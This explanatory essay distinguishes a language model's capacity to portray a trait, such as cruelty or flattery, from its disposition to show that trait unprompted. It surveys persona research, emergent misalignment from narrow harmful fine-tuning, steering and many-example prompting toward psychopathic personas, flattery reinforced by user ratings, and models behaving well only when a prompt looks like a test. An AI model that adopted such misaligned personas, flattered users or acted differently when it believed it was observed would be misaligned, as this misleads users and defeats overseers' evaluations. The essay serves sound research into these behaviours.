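# Confusing a language model's capacity to portray a trait with a disposition to show it

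## How a language model comes to have many characters and one default

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer people. Chat models are mostly polite. Suppose a novelist asks one about plot and punctuation, and its answers are patient and kind. Then she asks for a scene in which a father humiliates his son at dinner, and the model writes a believably cruel father who waits until the guests are listening before he reads the boy's school report aloud. The next morning she asks about semicolons, and the answer is as kind as before.

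When a model writes a cruel scene, the cruelty must still be "in" the model in a thin sense, but people usually want to know whether the model is liable to be cruel to them. The question becomes practical when a developer has trained a model out of a trait (a pattern of behaviour that people can recognise across many situations, such as honesty, cruelty or flattery) and a tester then brings the trait back by asking for it. The test shows that the model can still portray the trait on request. Someone who concludes from this that the training failed, or only hid the trait, is mistaking that capacity for a disposition to show the trait unasked.

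*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a score for how strongly a model expresses a given character. The score depends on both the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), so the same model can score low under its ordinary prompt and high under a prompt that requests the character. Whether the high score is a concern depends on how a language model acquires its characters and what training does to them afterwards.

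### Predicting text by many authors

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the basic task of a language model as predicting which tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) are likely to come next in a sequence, assuming the text comes from the same source as the public internet. Formally, the model is a probability distribution $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$ over the next token, given all the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats.

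A language model learns characters even though this procedure doesn't specify any, because text has authors and a guess about the author improves a guess about the next word. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, whose type was not labeled. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each a list of ten simple propositions, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

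The network's own articles were much like the originals. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A linear classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, although the training data contained no labels for the types. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, and the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

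Andreas argues that the network as a whole had no coherent set of beliefs, though one could easily make it act like an author who did. It also had no default author. Without intervention, it wrote as each type about as often as that type appeared in training. When Andreas changed its starting state, it acquired something like a default but lost none of its abilities, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed the same.

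The encyclopedia is a toy example, and real authors do not write lists of propositions. Andreas also describes a more natural case. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit learned to track whether a reviewer was pleased or annoyed, and it predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, though the training data did not include star ratings. Forcing the unit to its highest or lowest value made the network write glowing or scathing reviews.

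When a large model is trained on general text, the authors and the people they write about are far more varied. Researchers use the word *persona* for a character that a model can write or speak as. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, describe a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses a stricter definition that excludes characters a model plays without any stable profile behind them. The looser definition is enough for the example of the novelist's father.

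Many of these characters are unpleasant. Novels, court reports and web forums are full of cruel people, and a network that could not anticipate what a cruel person says next would predict such text badly. A good predictor of human writing should therefore be able to write cruelty, and this ability needs no special explanation.

### The stages of training

*Pretraining* is the long first stage. A training program runs the network on an enormous quantity of general text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Minder and colleagues pretrained a model of 3 billion weights, small by commercial standards, on 500 billion tokens. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which has no settled identity. It can already serve as a crude assistant if given the start of a transcript in which an assistant is being helpful, because the most likely continuation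 is another helpful answer.

*Midtraining* is a shorter, later stage of training on selected text. Minder and colleagues use the word for the "cooldown" at the end of pretraining, when the adjustments to the weights get smaller. Developers can use this stage to add material that ordinary text lacks. Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, has used a separate midtraining phase to train on stories in which AI systems behave admirably.

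*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it can happen at almost any point after pretraining. *Post-training* is the set of final stages that shape how the model answers users, and fine-tuning is a large part of it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ingredients. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce curated conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a second model scores them according to what people have preferred in the past, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The third ingredient is training against a written statement of principles. Post-training produces *the Assistant*, the persona a chat model takes by default.

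Post-training is much smaller than pretraining (Minder and colleagues used 300,000 short conversations for theirs), but it can change a trait substantially. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how, in April 2025, OpenAI tuned an update of its model GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. The updated model flattered everyone and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Lambert also ranks the ways of changing a model's behaviour by how much they achieve. Prompting, which the novelist used, leaves the weights unchanged. It works surprisingly well, but its effect is unstable. *Steering* alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Training alters the weights, and so changes how every later conversation begins.

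### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, combine these ideas in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and cite both Andreas and Shanahan among its sources. They add a name, a more careful statement of the idea and a survey of the evidence.

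On the persona selection model, a base model already contains a spread of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, including that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example works as evidence. If the Assistant answers patiently in an example, the hypotheses that predicted patience gain weight and those that predicted rudeness lose it. Post-training narrows the spread but doesn't reduce it to a single hypothesis, so a conversation can still shift which version of the Assistant appears. *Where is the Mind?* likewise describes post-training as moving weight towards the Assistant without eliminating the other personas.

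If that is right, it explains her week with the model. The kind answers came from the Assistant, and in a way so did the scene, because a kind assistant would write a villain for a novelist. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

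They offer three kinds of evidence, one of which is the way training generalises. Researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance giving the United States 38 states. A person who used those names might well be living then, though the names alone do not imply it.

Another piece of evidence is that chat models behave like the people and machines in their training text. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This seems the weakest of the three, because almost any account of a system trained on human writing would predict some human phrasing, and Marks and colleagues concede that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their view.

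The remaining evidence comes from inside the network. Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles, recorded their internal activity, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers, and the default Assistant was close to the consultants and reviewers. One of the models, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's answers through the base version, they found nearly the same directions, which suggests that the model represented characters in this way before it was trained to be the Assistant. However, this is only one model, and the base version was reading text that the chat version had written. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) partly addresses these limitations. It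 follows four personas through 17 saved stages of another model's pretraining and finds that their internal directions appear early and then stay stable.

Minder and colleagues varied pretraining while keeping post-training the same. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. On a test of risky choices in moral dilemmas, their larger models did 19 percentage points better when the reflections were spread through all of pretraining than when they were saved for midtraining. The benefit shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the persona that the reflections had built up. Both results are consistent with the Assistant inheriting its character from personas already present in the model. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that whatever a network learns early tends to persist. Minder and colleagues still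 call it a hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It allows for post-training to teach new abilities, such as the format for calling a software tool, and doesn't require the Assistant to be the same in every context. They also report results that don't fit its simplest version well. In one test, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between an innocuous probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made to continue the *user's* line, it wrote the outcome leading to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically stayed near even odds over many variants of the test. In another test, the model refused to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax even though the text contained no assistant.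 Besides selecting who speaks in the Assistant's turn, post-training had evidently changed how the model would continue some content in any voice.

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, lies behind the characters. On one view, a hidden agent with its own goals is behind the Assistant, and a cruel answer might be a glimpse of it. Shanahan and colleagues rejected this for base models. They argue that users who coax abuse out of a chat model have shown that it can support disagreeable characters, but have not uncovered "an entity with its own agenda". They use the game of twenty questions as an analogy. If the user regenerates the final answer of a model that claims to have thought of an object, it will sometimes name a different object that still fits all its earlier answers. This could not happen if it had fixed on an object at the start. This is a good argument against assuming a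 single true self, but it cannot rule out that heavy post-training might build something more like an agent, a possibility that Marks and colleagues leave open.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest known case of narrow training changing a broad default is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the original dataset held 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer containing a security flaw. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance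 was asked for quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank. Flawed code is not enough by itself to cause the change. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing produced it in the original study. The persona selection model can explain this, because a programmer who slips a security hole into a stranger's project is probably malicious, while one who writes the same hole for a lesson on security is only doing what the lesson needs. Later work also supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trace the internal features behind the effect to web documents about villains and domination.

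## Fact, capacity and disposition: three things training can change

The model that suggested robbing a bank could presumably write about bank robbers before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning changed when it brought them up. Describing such a change accurately requires separate terms for what a model can recall, what it can write on request, and what it does without being asked.

### The definitions and their measures

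A model has *access to a fact* if it correctly answers at least one prompt that does not contain the answer. "What is the capital of Australia?" meets this condition. "Is the capital of Australia Canberra or Sydney?" contains the answer, so a model that did not know the fact would still be right about half the time by guessing.

A model has the *capacity to portray* a trait if it can produce behaviour typical of the trait when a prompt calls for it. The dinner scene shows that the novelist's chat model can portray cruelty. The prompt may name the trait, because the word "cruel" doesn't supply the dialogue or other details, which came from the model. A prompt that included ten lines of the father's speech would supply more of the scene, and there is no sharp line between portraying and copying.

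A *disposition* is a tendency to show a trait when the situation allows it but the prompt doesn't ask for it. For example, a user who pastes in a clumsy poem and asks for an opinion gives the model an opportunity to flatter without requesting flattery. A question about the boiling point of ethanol offers hardly any such opportunity, so a plain answer is poor evidence of whether the model tends to flatter.

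Disposition and capacity each have a measurable counterpart. The *default rate* is how often the trait appears over a stated set of situations in which nothing asks for it. The *cued rate* is how often it appears in the same situations once the prompt asks the model to portray it. Let $S$ be the set of situations, $w_s$ the share of situation $s$ in the set, and $p(s)$ the probability that the model's response to $s$ shows the trait. If $k$ is an added instruction, such as "answer as a flatterer would", then

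$$\text{default rate} = \sum_{s \in S} w_s \, p(s), \qquad \text{cued rate} = \sum_{s \in S} w_s \, p(s + k).$$

Both sums use the same model and differ only in the prompt. The cued rate depends on the particular instruction used, and a model that scores low with a clumsy instruction may do well with a better one. A measured cued rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's capacity.

To say that a model can access a fact or portray a trait is to say that a suitable prompt exists, so a few good examples can establish either claim. A single example might be luck, since a model that draws its tokens at random could in principle produce any fact or insult. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, handles this with two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task. The task counts as impossible for the model below a vanishingly small $\epsilon$,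 and the model counts as reliably capable of it above a chosen $\delta$. For portrayal, a sensible $\delta$ depends on the purpose. A novelist has little use for a model that manages a believable villain once in fifty attempts, while someone checking whether a model can be prompted to encourage self-harm may care about far rarer successes.

To say that a model has a disposition is to make a claim about how it behaves on average. A few examples show very little about that, especially if the tester went looking for them.

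### A default rate needs a set of situations

Suppose a model flatters its user in 2% of ordinary chats and in 30% of sessions where it runs tools and reports on the user's code. If a developer samples nine chats for every tool session, the default rate is 4.8%. If she samples equal numbers of each, it is 16%, and if she tests only chats, it is 2%. All three rates are correct for the same weights, so a figure such as 5% is meaningful only if she also states which kinds of session she sampled and in what proportion.

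In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise existing tests of *propensities*, their word for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. They say the tests often reduce behaviour to a single score that changes with the mix of situations tested, and that many ask a model what it would do instead of observing what it does.

The second habit is risky because a model's actions can differ from its words. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that act through tools, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a "knowing-doing gap" in which what a model writes about a situation fits badly with what it does as an agent. This is a good reason not to assume that a rate measured in chat carries over to tool use, though it doesn't establish how large the gap is for flattery or cruelty in any given model.

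### Why showing a trait implies being able to, and not the reverse

A model that flatters its users unasked has shown that it can flatter, but a model that can flatter may do so only when asked. This is obvious when stated plainly but easy to forget, because the ability and the habit so often go together in people. Most of us see our neighbours only as they behave without being asked to play a part. If one of them humiliates his son at dinner, nobody supposes that a guest requested it. A chat model, however, will write that scene in seconds for anyone who asks.

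The two rates can combine in four ways.

| | High cued rate | Low cued rate |
|---|---|---|
| High default rate | A model that flatters everyone and can also write a flatterer on request | Only if the request gets in the way: a model that flatters users unasked but declines an instruction to act as a flatterer |
| Low default rate | The novelist's model, kind in its own answers and able to write a cruel father | The network trained on Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, which could only list propositions and had no means of flattering or insulting anyone |

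A model that often shows a trait by default must have the capacity to show it. The columns can still pair a high default rate with a low cued rate, because they record measured behavior, and an instruction can set off a refusal or a caricature so broad that no judge would accept it as the trait.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have measured something close to both rates. They wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy, so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Twelve models answered them without a system prompt, and again under seven system prompts graded from one extreme of the tendency to the other. The researchers used the right and wrong answers to estimate each model's position on a scale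 with written descriptions for levels from −3 to +3.

Llama 3.3 had almost no colour preference by default (−0.02), but its position closely followed the prompts (correlation 0.96). Llama 3.2 had a strong appetite for risk by default (−2.79) and followed the prompts about as closely (0.95). Nemotron was nearly neutral on introversion by default (−0.14) and hardly followed the prompts (0.12). The correlation was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, so the default was usually a poor guide to what a prompt could bring out. However, the correlation measures how closely a model follows its prompts, which is only a proxy for how often a trait appears, and results for a mild tendency such as liking red may not apply to cruelty.

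Low readings are harder to interpret than high ones. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side about questions beyond its knowledge even when prompted to overreach, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could not tell whether it was unable to follow the prompts or resisted them. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity is expressed on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, according to van Duijn and colleagues, a base model that can't reply in a test's format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings.

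The distinction between competence and performance doesn't line up neatly with the one between capacity and disposition, though. The default rate and the cued rate both summarize performance, the first without a request for the trait and the second with one. A tester infers competence from the best performance she can get. A disposition is a regular pattern in performance, and a model might be highly competent at portraying cruelty without having such a pattern.

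There is also a mathematical difference, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use to build their scale. In the usual model of ability, the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty, $a$ a measure of how sharply the odds change, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a tendency, they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

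$$P \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Success is now likely only when $\theta$, the strength of the tendency, lies between $b_l$ and $b_u$. For example, suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds \$100 while the blue pot holds \$101. Even a slight preference for red makes it choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds \$200, only a much stronger preference does so. Flattery plausibly works this way too, since a model with no inclination to please its user might be as unhelpful as one that praises everything.

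If a tendency were just another ability, measuring it should not improve predictions of a model's performance once its abilities are known. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They used six ordinary benchmarks that were not designed to measure tendencies, and added ratings of the tendencies each question called on. On benchmarks the classifier had not seen, the ratings raised its prediction score by 0.019, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect prediction earns 1, and the gain appeared for 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These results modestly support treating tendencies as separate from abilities.

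### Losing a fact and losing a default

A model has lost a fact when it can't produce the answer under any prompt that doesn't already contain it. Testers can't try every prompt, so a single new prompt could always show that the model still has the fact.

A fact may also be stored even though a particular question fails to retrieve it. In 1966, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished the *availability* of a human memory from its *accessibility*. People who could not recall a word from a list often produced it once they heard the name of its category. Language models have their own version of this problem, the *reversal curse*. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that can name a given celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. Models reverse such facts without difficulty when the prompt states them, so the failure lies in how training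 stored the fact. A tester who gave only the parent's name and asked for the celebrity would wrongly report that the model had lost the fact.

Training shifts a disposition when it changes which of several available behaviours a model shows by default. Suppose a model used to greet every poem with rapture and, after further training, gives a candid opinion instead. The model can still produce the rapture if prompted. That doesn't refute the claim that people who share poems now get a candid opinion, because the claim is about what happens when nobody asks for rapture. By contrast, if a prompt recovers a fact the model was said to have lost, the claim that it lost the fact is false.

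### Actors, honest people and con men

An actor who plays murderers every night has a high cued rate for menace but presumably a default rate of zero for murder. The novelist's model likewise portrays a trait when cued without showing it by default.

An honest person who can lie is a slightly harder case. If she were alone in the house, she could convincingly tell a burglar that her husband was asleep upstairs. She is honest because of what she ordinarily does, and it would be strange to say she isn't just because she can lie well. If anything, we give people more credit for honesty when they could have lied.

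The con man is a difficulty for these definitions. For weeks he repays small loans on time and points out mistakes in his own favour. His default rate for honesty is close to 100%, so a careless use of the definitions would class him as an honest man. That use makes two mistakes. It overlooks a cue, since he needed his victim's trust and a cue does not have to be an instruction. It also leaves out situations like the afternoon when she hands him her savings. If the set included enough such afternoons, his rate would fall and reveal his dishonesty. If no such afternoon ever comes, neither counting his behaviour nor applying the definitions can distinguish him from an honest man. The same limit applies to a model that behaves well because its prompt looks like a test.

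Portraying a trait and having it can also produce the same words. "You will never be a writer" could be the father's line to his son in the dinner scene, or the model's reply when the novelist pastes in her first chapter and asks what it thinks. A judge who sees only that sentence can't tell which it is, so anyone counting cruel responses has to read the prompt as well.

### What psychologists found when they asked people

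Psychologists have long made a similar distinction when designing tests. Lee Cronbach separated tests of *maximum performance*, such as an arithmetic exam, in which people do the best they can, from tests of *typical performance*, which are meant to find out what people usually do. A cued rate resembles a measure of maximum performance, and a default rate resembles a measure of typical performance.

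Paulhus and Martin (1988), in *Functional Flexibility*, applied the idea to personality. Ordinary questionnaires have people describe what they are like, in effect summarising their recent behaviour. Paulhus and Martin instead asked, "How capable are you of being dominant when the situation requires it?", and repeated the question for 15 other attributes, including warm and cold ones. Warmth and coldness were opposites on the ordinary ratings, as one would expect, because a person who is typically warm can't also be typically cold. On the capability ratings, however, someone capable of warmth was as likely as not to be capable of coldness too. If the same holds for language models, training a model to be kind gives no particular reason to expect it to lose its capacity for cruelty.

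However, these were self-reports, and some people may rate themselves as good at everything, which would make opposite capabilities look more compatible than they are. Hofsess and Tracey (2005) set out to challenge the separation of capabilities from traits on related grounds in *The Interpersonal Circumplex As a Model of Interpersonal Capabilities*. They used questionnaires from 206 students and took account of a general factor that runs through all the ratings.

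Evidence also comes from brain injury, which can change a person's conduct without removing their knowledge of how to behave. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a patient, known as E.V.R., who had been a successful professional with a happy marriage until he had surgery for a tumour at the front of his brain. Afterwards he divorced twice and went bankrupt in business ventures whose failure was predictable. Yet he still knew how people ought to behave, and could reason sensibly about social situations on paper. Other patients may also lose some of the abilities that good conduct requires. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 people who had damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes with 23 healthy volunteers, and found that the patients were worse at reading emotion from nonverbal expression.

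### Trying, and masked dispositions

According to the simplest *conditional analysis* of ability in philosophy, a person who would do something if she tried is able to do it. The analysis has well-known counterexamples, but it explains why a pianist sitting on a bus has not lost her ability to play.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of trying, but a tester can still check whether an output was aimed at the task by changing the details of the prompt or only its wording. If the novelist replaces the school report with a broken window, a model that is portraying a cruel father should say something cruel about the window. If she only rewords the request, the response should still be cruel. If she had instead told the model to repeat a cruel sentence she had written, replacing the school report would not have changed the output, and the output would not be evidence that the model can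 portray cruelty.

Dispositions can be analyzed in the same way. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. A glass packed in foam survives the fall but is still fragile, and philosophers say that the foam *masks* the disposition. A system prompt that forbids flattery can likewise mask a chat model's disposition to flatter, so that its default rate of flattery is low while the prompt is there and high once the developer deletes it.

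If training only hid a trait, then it works like the foam around the glass. The natural test is to remove something, such as a system prompt or an output filter, and see whether the trait returns unasked. A request to portray the trait adds something instead, like hitting the glass with a hammer, which would break a sturdy glass too. But training changes the weights themselves, so there may be no separate foam to remove. In that case, a tester can look for ordinary situations, unlike those used in the training, in which the old behaviour returns without a request.

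## A probability model of a trait that is rarely shown but easily portrayed

Training could make cruelty rare in a language model's ordinary conversation and still leave it able to write a cruel father for a novelist as convincingly as before, even if cruelty is not a separate part of the model that can be removed. A small probability model explains most of how this could happen. It treats whatever the language model writes as a weighted blend of what its personas would write, with weights that depend on the prompt.

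### Prior weights and evidence

*PICLe* (2024), which presents a method for bringing out chosen personas with examples in the prompt, writes a language model's output as a mixture. For a finite list of personas, the formula is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a possible response and $z$ a persona. $P(z \mid x)$ is the weight of persona $z$ given the prompt, and $P(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that this persona responds with $y$. *R²A* (2026) splits the output in the same way and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. Cruelty can become rarer because the cruel persona loses weight, or because it keeps its weight but writes less cruelly.

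Bayes' rule gives the weights, and it is easiest to use with odds. Let $c$ be the cruel persona and $c'$ everything else the model might speak as. Then

$$\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c')} \times \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}.$$

The left side is the odds that the cruel persona is speaking, given the prompt. $P(c)/P(c')$ is the *prior odds*, the odds before the prompt is considered. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training changes these odds, and the conversation then shifts them further. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable this prompt is in a text where the cruel persona speaks next and in a text where someone else does. A question about semicolons is about equally probable in both, so its ratio is near 1 and the odds hardly change. A request for a father who humiliates his son at dinner is nearly always followed by such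 a father, so its ratio is very large.

A persona's prior weight $P(c)$ is a probability, and should not be confused with the weights of the network.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two personas, a cruel one that always writes cruelly and a kind one that never does. Each starts with a prior weight of 0.5. Training then cuts the cruel persona's prior weight to 0.01 and changes nothing else. Ordinary questions favour neither persona, while a request to play a cruel character favours the cruel one by 1,000 to 1. These numbers are illustrative.

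After training, the default rate of cruelty is 1%. When someone asks for a cruel character, the odds become

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1000 \approx 10.1,$$

which is a probability of 10.1/11.1, or about 91%. Before training, the same request produced cruelty 99.9% of the time. The default rate has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was, and the cued rate has fallen by less than a tenth.

Suppose instead that training had damaged the capacity. The cruel persona keeps its prior weight of 0.5 but produces cruel text only 20% of the time and bland text otherwise. The default rate is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A request still selects the cruel persona almost every time, but only about 20% of the responses are cruel.

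| | Before training | Lower prior weight | Damaged persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of the cruel persona | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| How often that persona writes cruelly | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Default rate | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| Cued rate | 99.9% | 91% | 20% |

The model with a 1% default rate of cruelty has lost almost none of its ability to portray cruelty, while the model with a 10% default rate has lost most of it. A tester who measured only default rates might conclude that the first model had lost more.

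A stronger request also affects the two models differently. If the prompt favours the cruel persona by 100,000 to 1, the model with the lower prior weight is back at 99.9%, while the damaged one stays at 20% however strong the prompt is. A single low cued rate doesn't prove damage. If training had cut the prior weight to 1 in 100,000, the original request would produce cruelty only about 1% of the time, even though the persona would be intact.

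Weak evidence also matters, because it is common in ordinary conversations. Suppose a user is rude, and rudeness favours the cruel persona by 3 to 1. The original model would respond cruelly 75% of the time, and the model with the lower prior weight about 3% of the time. The training has made a real difference for the rude user, even though anyone who wants a cruel character can still get one.

### Adding examples and steering

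Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the example, training moved the log odds of cruelty from 0 to −4.6. The request adds 6.9, giving 2.3, which is a probability of 91%. The *sigmoid* function $\sigma$ converts log odds to probability. Its S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flattens toward both ends, so adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 1% to just under 3%, but raises 50% to 73%.

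Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether real models follow this additive pattern. They pushed models towards a persona in two ways at once, by filling the prompt with examples and by using activation steering. Each example was a question followed by the answer the persona would give.

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. To build a steering vector for a persona such as psychopathy, Bigelow and colleagues recorded one layer's activations on questions paired with the psychopathic answer and on questions paired with the opposite answer, then subtracted the second average from the first. They added a multiple $m$ of this vector to the same layer while the model answered new questions. A positive $m$ pushes the model towards the persona,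 and a negative $m$ pushes it away.

There is a simple reason to expect steering to act like a change in the prior. Suppose a weighted sum of the activations $v$, written $w \cdot v$ plus a constant, gives the log odds of the persona. Adding $m$ times the steering vector $d$ raises that sum by $m(w \cdot d)$, and this amount is the same whatever the prompt was. Examples, on the other hand, are evidence, and more of them should count for more. Putting these together, Bigelow and colleagues arrive at

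$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

$N$ is the number of examples and $b$ is the log prior odds without steering. The constant $a$ sets how strongly steering acts, $\gamma$ sets how strongly examples act, and $\alpha$ ensures that each further example has less effect than the one before.

The main test used five sets of 1,000 statements, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The models had to answer yes or no when asked whether they would say a statement. The persona's answer was yes for half the statements and no for the rest, so a model that had only become more likely to say yes would not have scored well. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 128, tried a range of steering strengths, and averaged the results for each number of examples over 100 random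 sequences.

The probability of a persona's answer rose along a sigmoid as the number of examples increased, and positive steering made it rise after fewer examples. The researchers fitted the equation's four constants separately for each model and set of statements. Each time, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results for those. Predictions correlated with measurements at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and at 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The equation also worked for traits the models claimed readily, such as an interest in science, though the correlation was lower (0.87). On a task without personas, where the examples taught a scrambled set of labels for financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

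Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the cruel persona's log prior odds are −4.6 and, again only for illustration, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, it takes about 21 examples to reach even odds without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to about 7. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the predicted and observed crossing points was 0.97.

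This is a very good fit for an equation with four constants, though most of the steering strengths left out of the fitting lay between ones used in it, which makes them easier to predict. The equation also has a limited range. With very strong steering, the models' answers drifted towards 50/50, and steering had no clear effect on one smaller model, phi-4-mini. The equation describes averages, so individual prompts could behave differently. The questions also asked the models what they would say, a practice that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticised in tests of tendencies.

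Calling the steering term a change in the prior is also an interpretation. A constant added to the log odds could equally represent a fixed piece of evidence attached to every prompt. Under either interpretation, a trait can be rare and still easy to portray, because enough evidence for a persona can outweigh a constant term against it.

### Does training change the weight or the persona?

Bigelow and colleagues changed prompts and activations but did no further training, so their results leave open what training does. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked at training itself, with a formula that has separate terms for a component's prior weight and for what the component does. After $n$ examples of some behaviour in the prompt, the expected probability of the next example is

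$$\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}.$$

$\rho^+$ is the prior weight of the component that produces the behaviour, and $P^+$ is the probability this component gives to a typical example. $\rho^-$ and $P^-$ are the same quantities for everything else, and $K$ sets how much each example counts. As $n$ grows, the expression approaches $P^+$ for any nonzero $\rho^+$, however small. Lowering the prior weight delays the rise, and damaging the component lowers the level at which the rise stops. The worked example includes both kinds of change.

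Arora and colleagues first tried this on small networks trained from scratch on strings of symbols from five artificial sources, in equal shares. They then fine-tuned the networks on just one source. A little fine-tuning moved the prior weight sharply towards that source and left what the networks had learned about the others mostly intact, but further fine-tuning eroded that too. The prior weight moved more slowly in larger networks. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of texts and widens the gap in probability between the preferred text and the rejected one. This lowered the probabilities the networks gave to typical symbols from every source, even the preferred one. Whether training changes only the weights of the components therefore depends on the method and on how long the training lasts.

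Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version gave lower prior weight to harmful answers and to several unattractive personas, but the behaviour came back with enough examples in the prompt. They conclude that real instruction training merely modifies the prior. That seems too strong, given their own results with small networks and the fact that it rests on constants fitted to a single pair of models.

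In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) provide another check. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter in one subject, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in other subjects. When they put the rates on a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, much as log odds do, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line. That line was roughly the same for different models.

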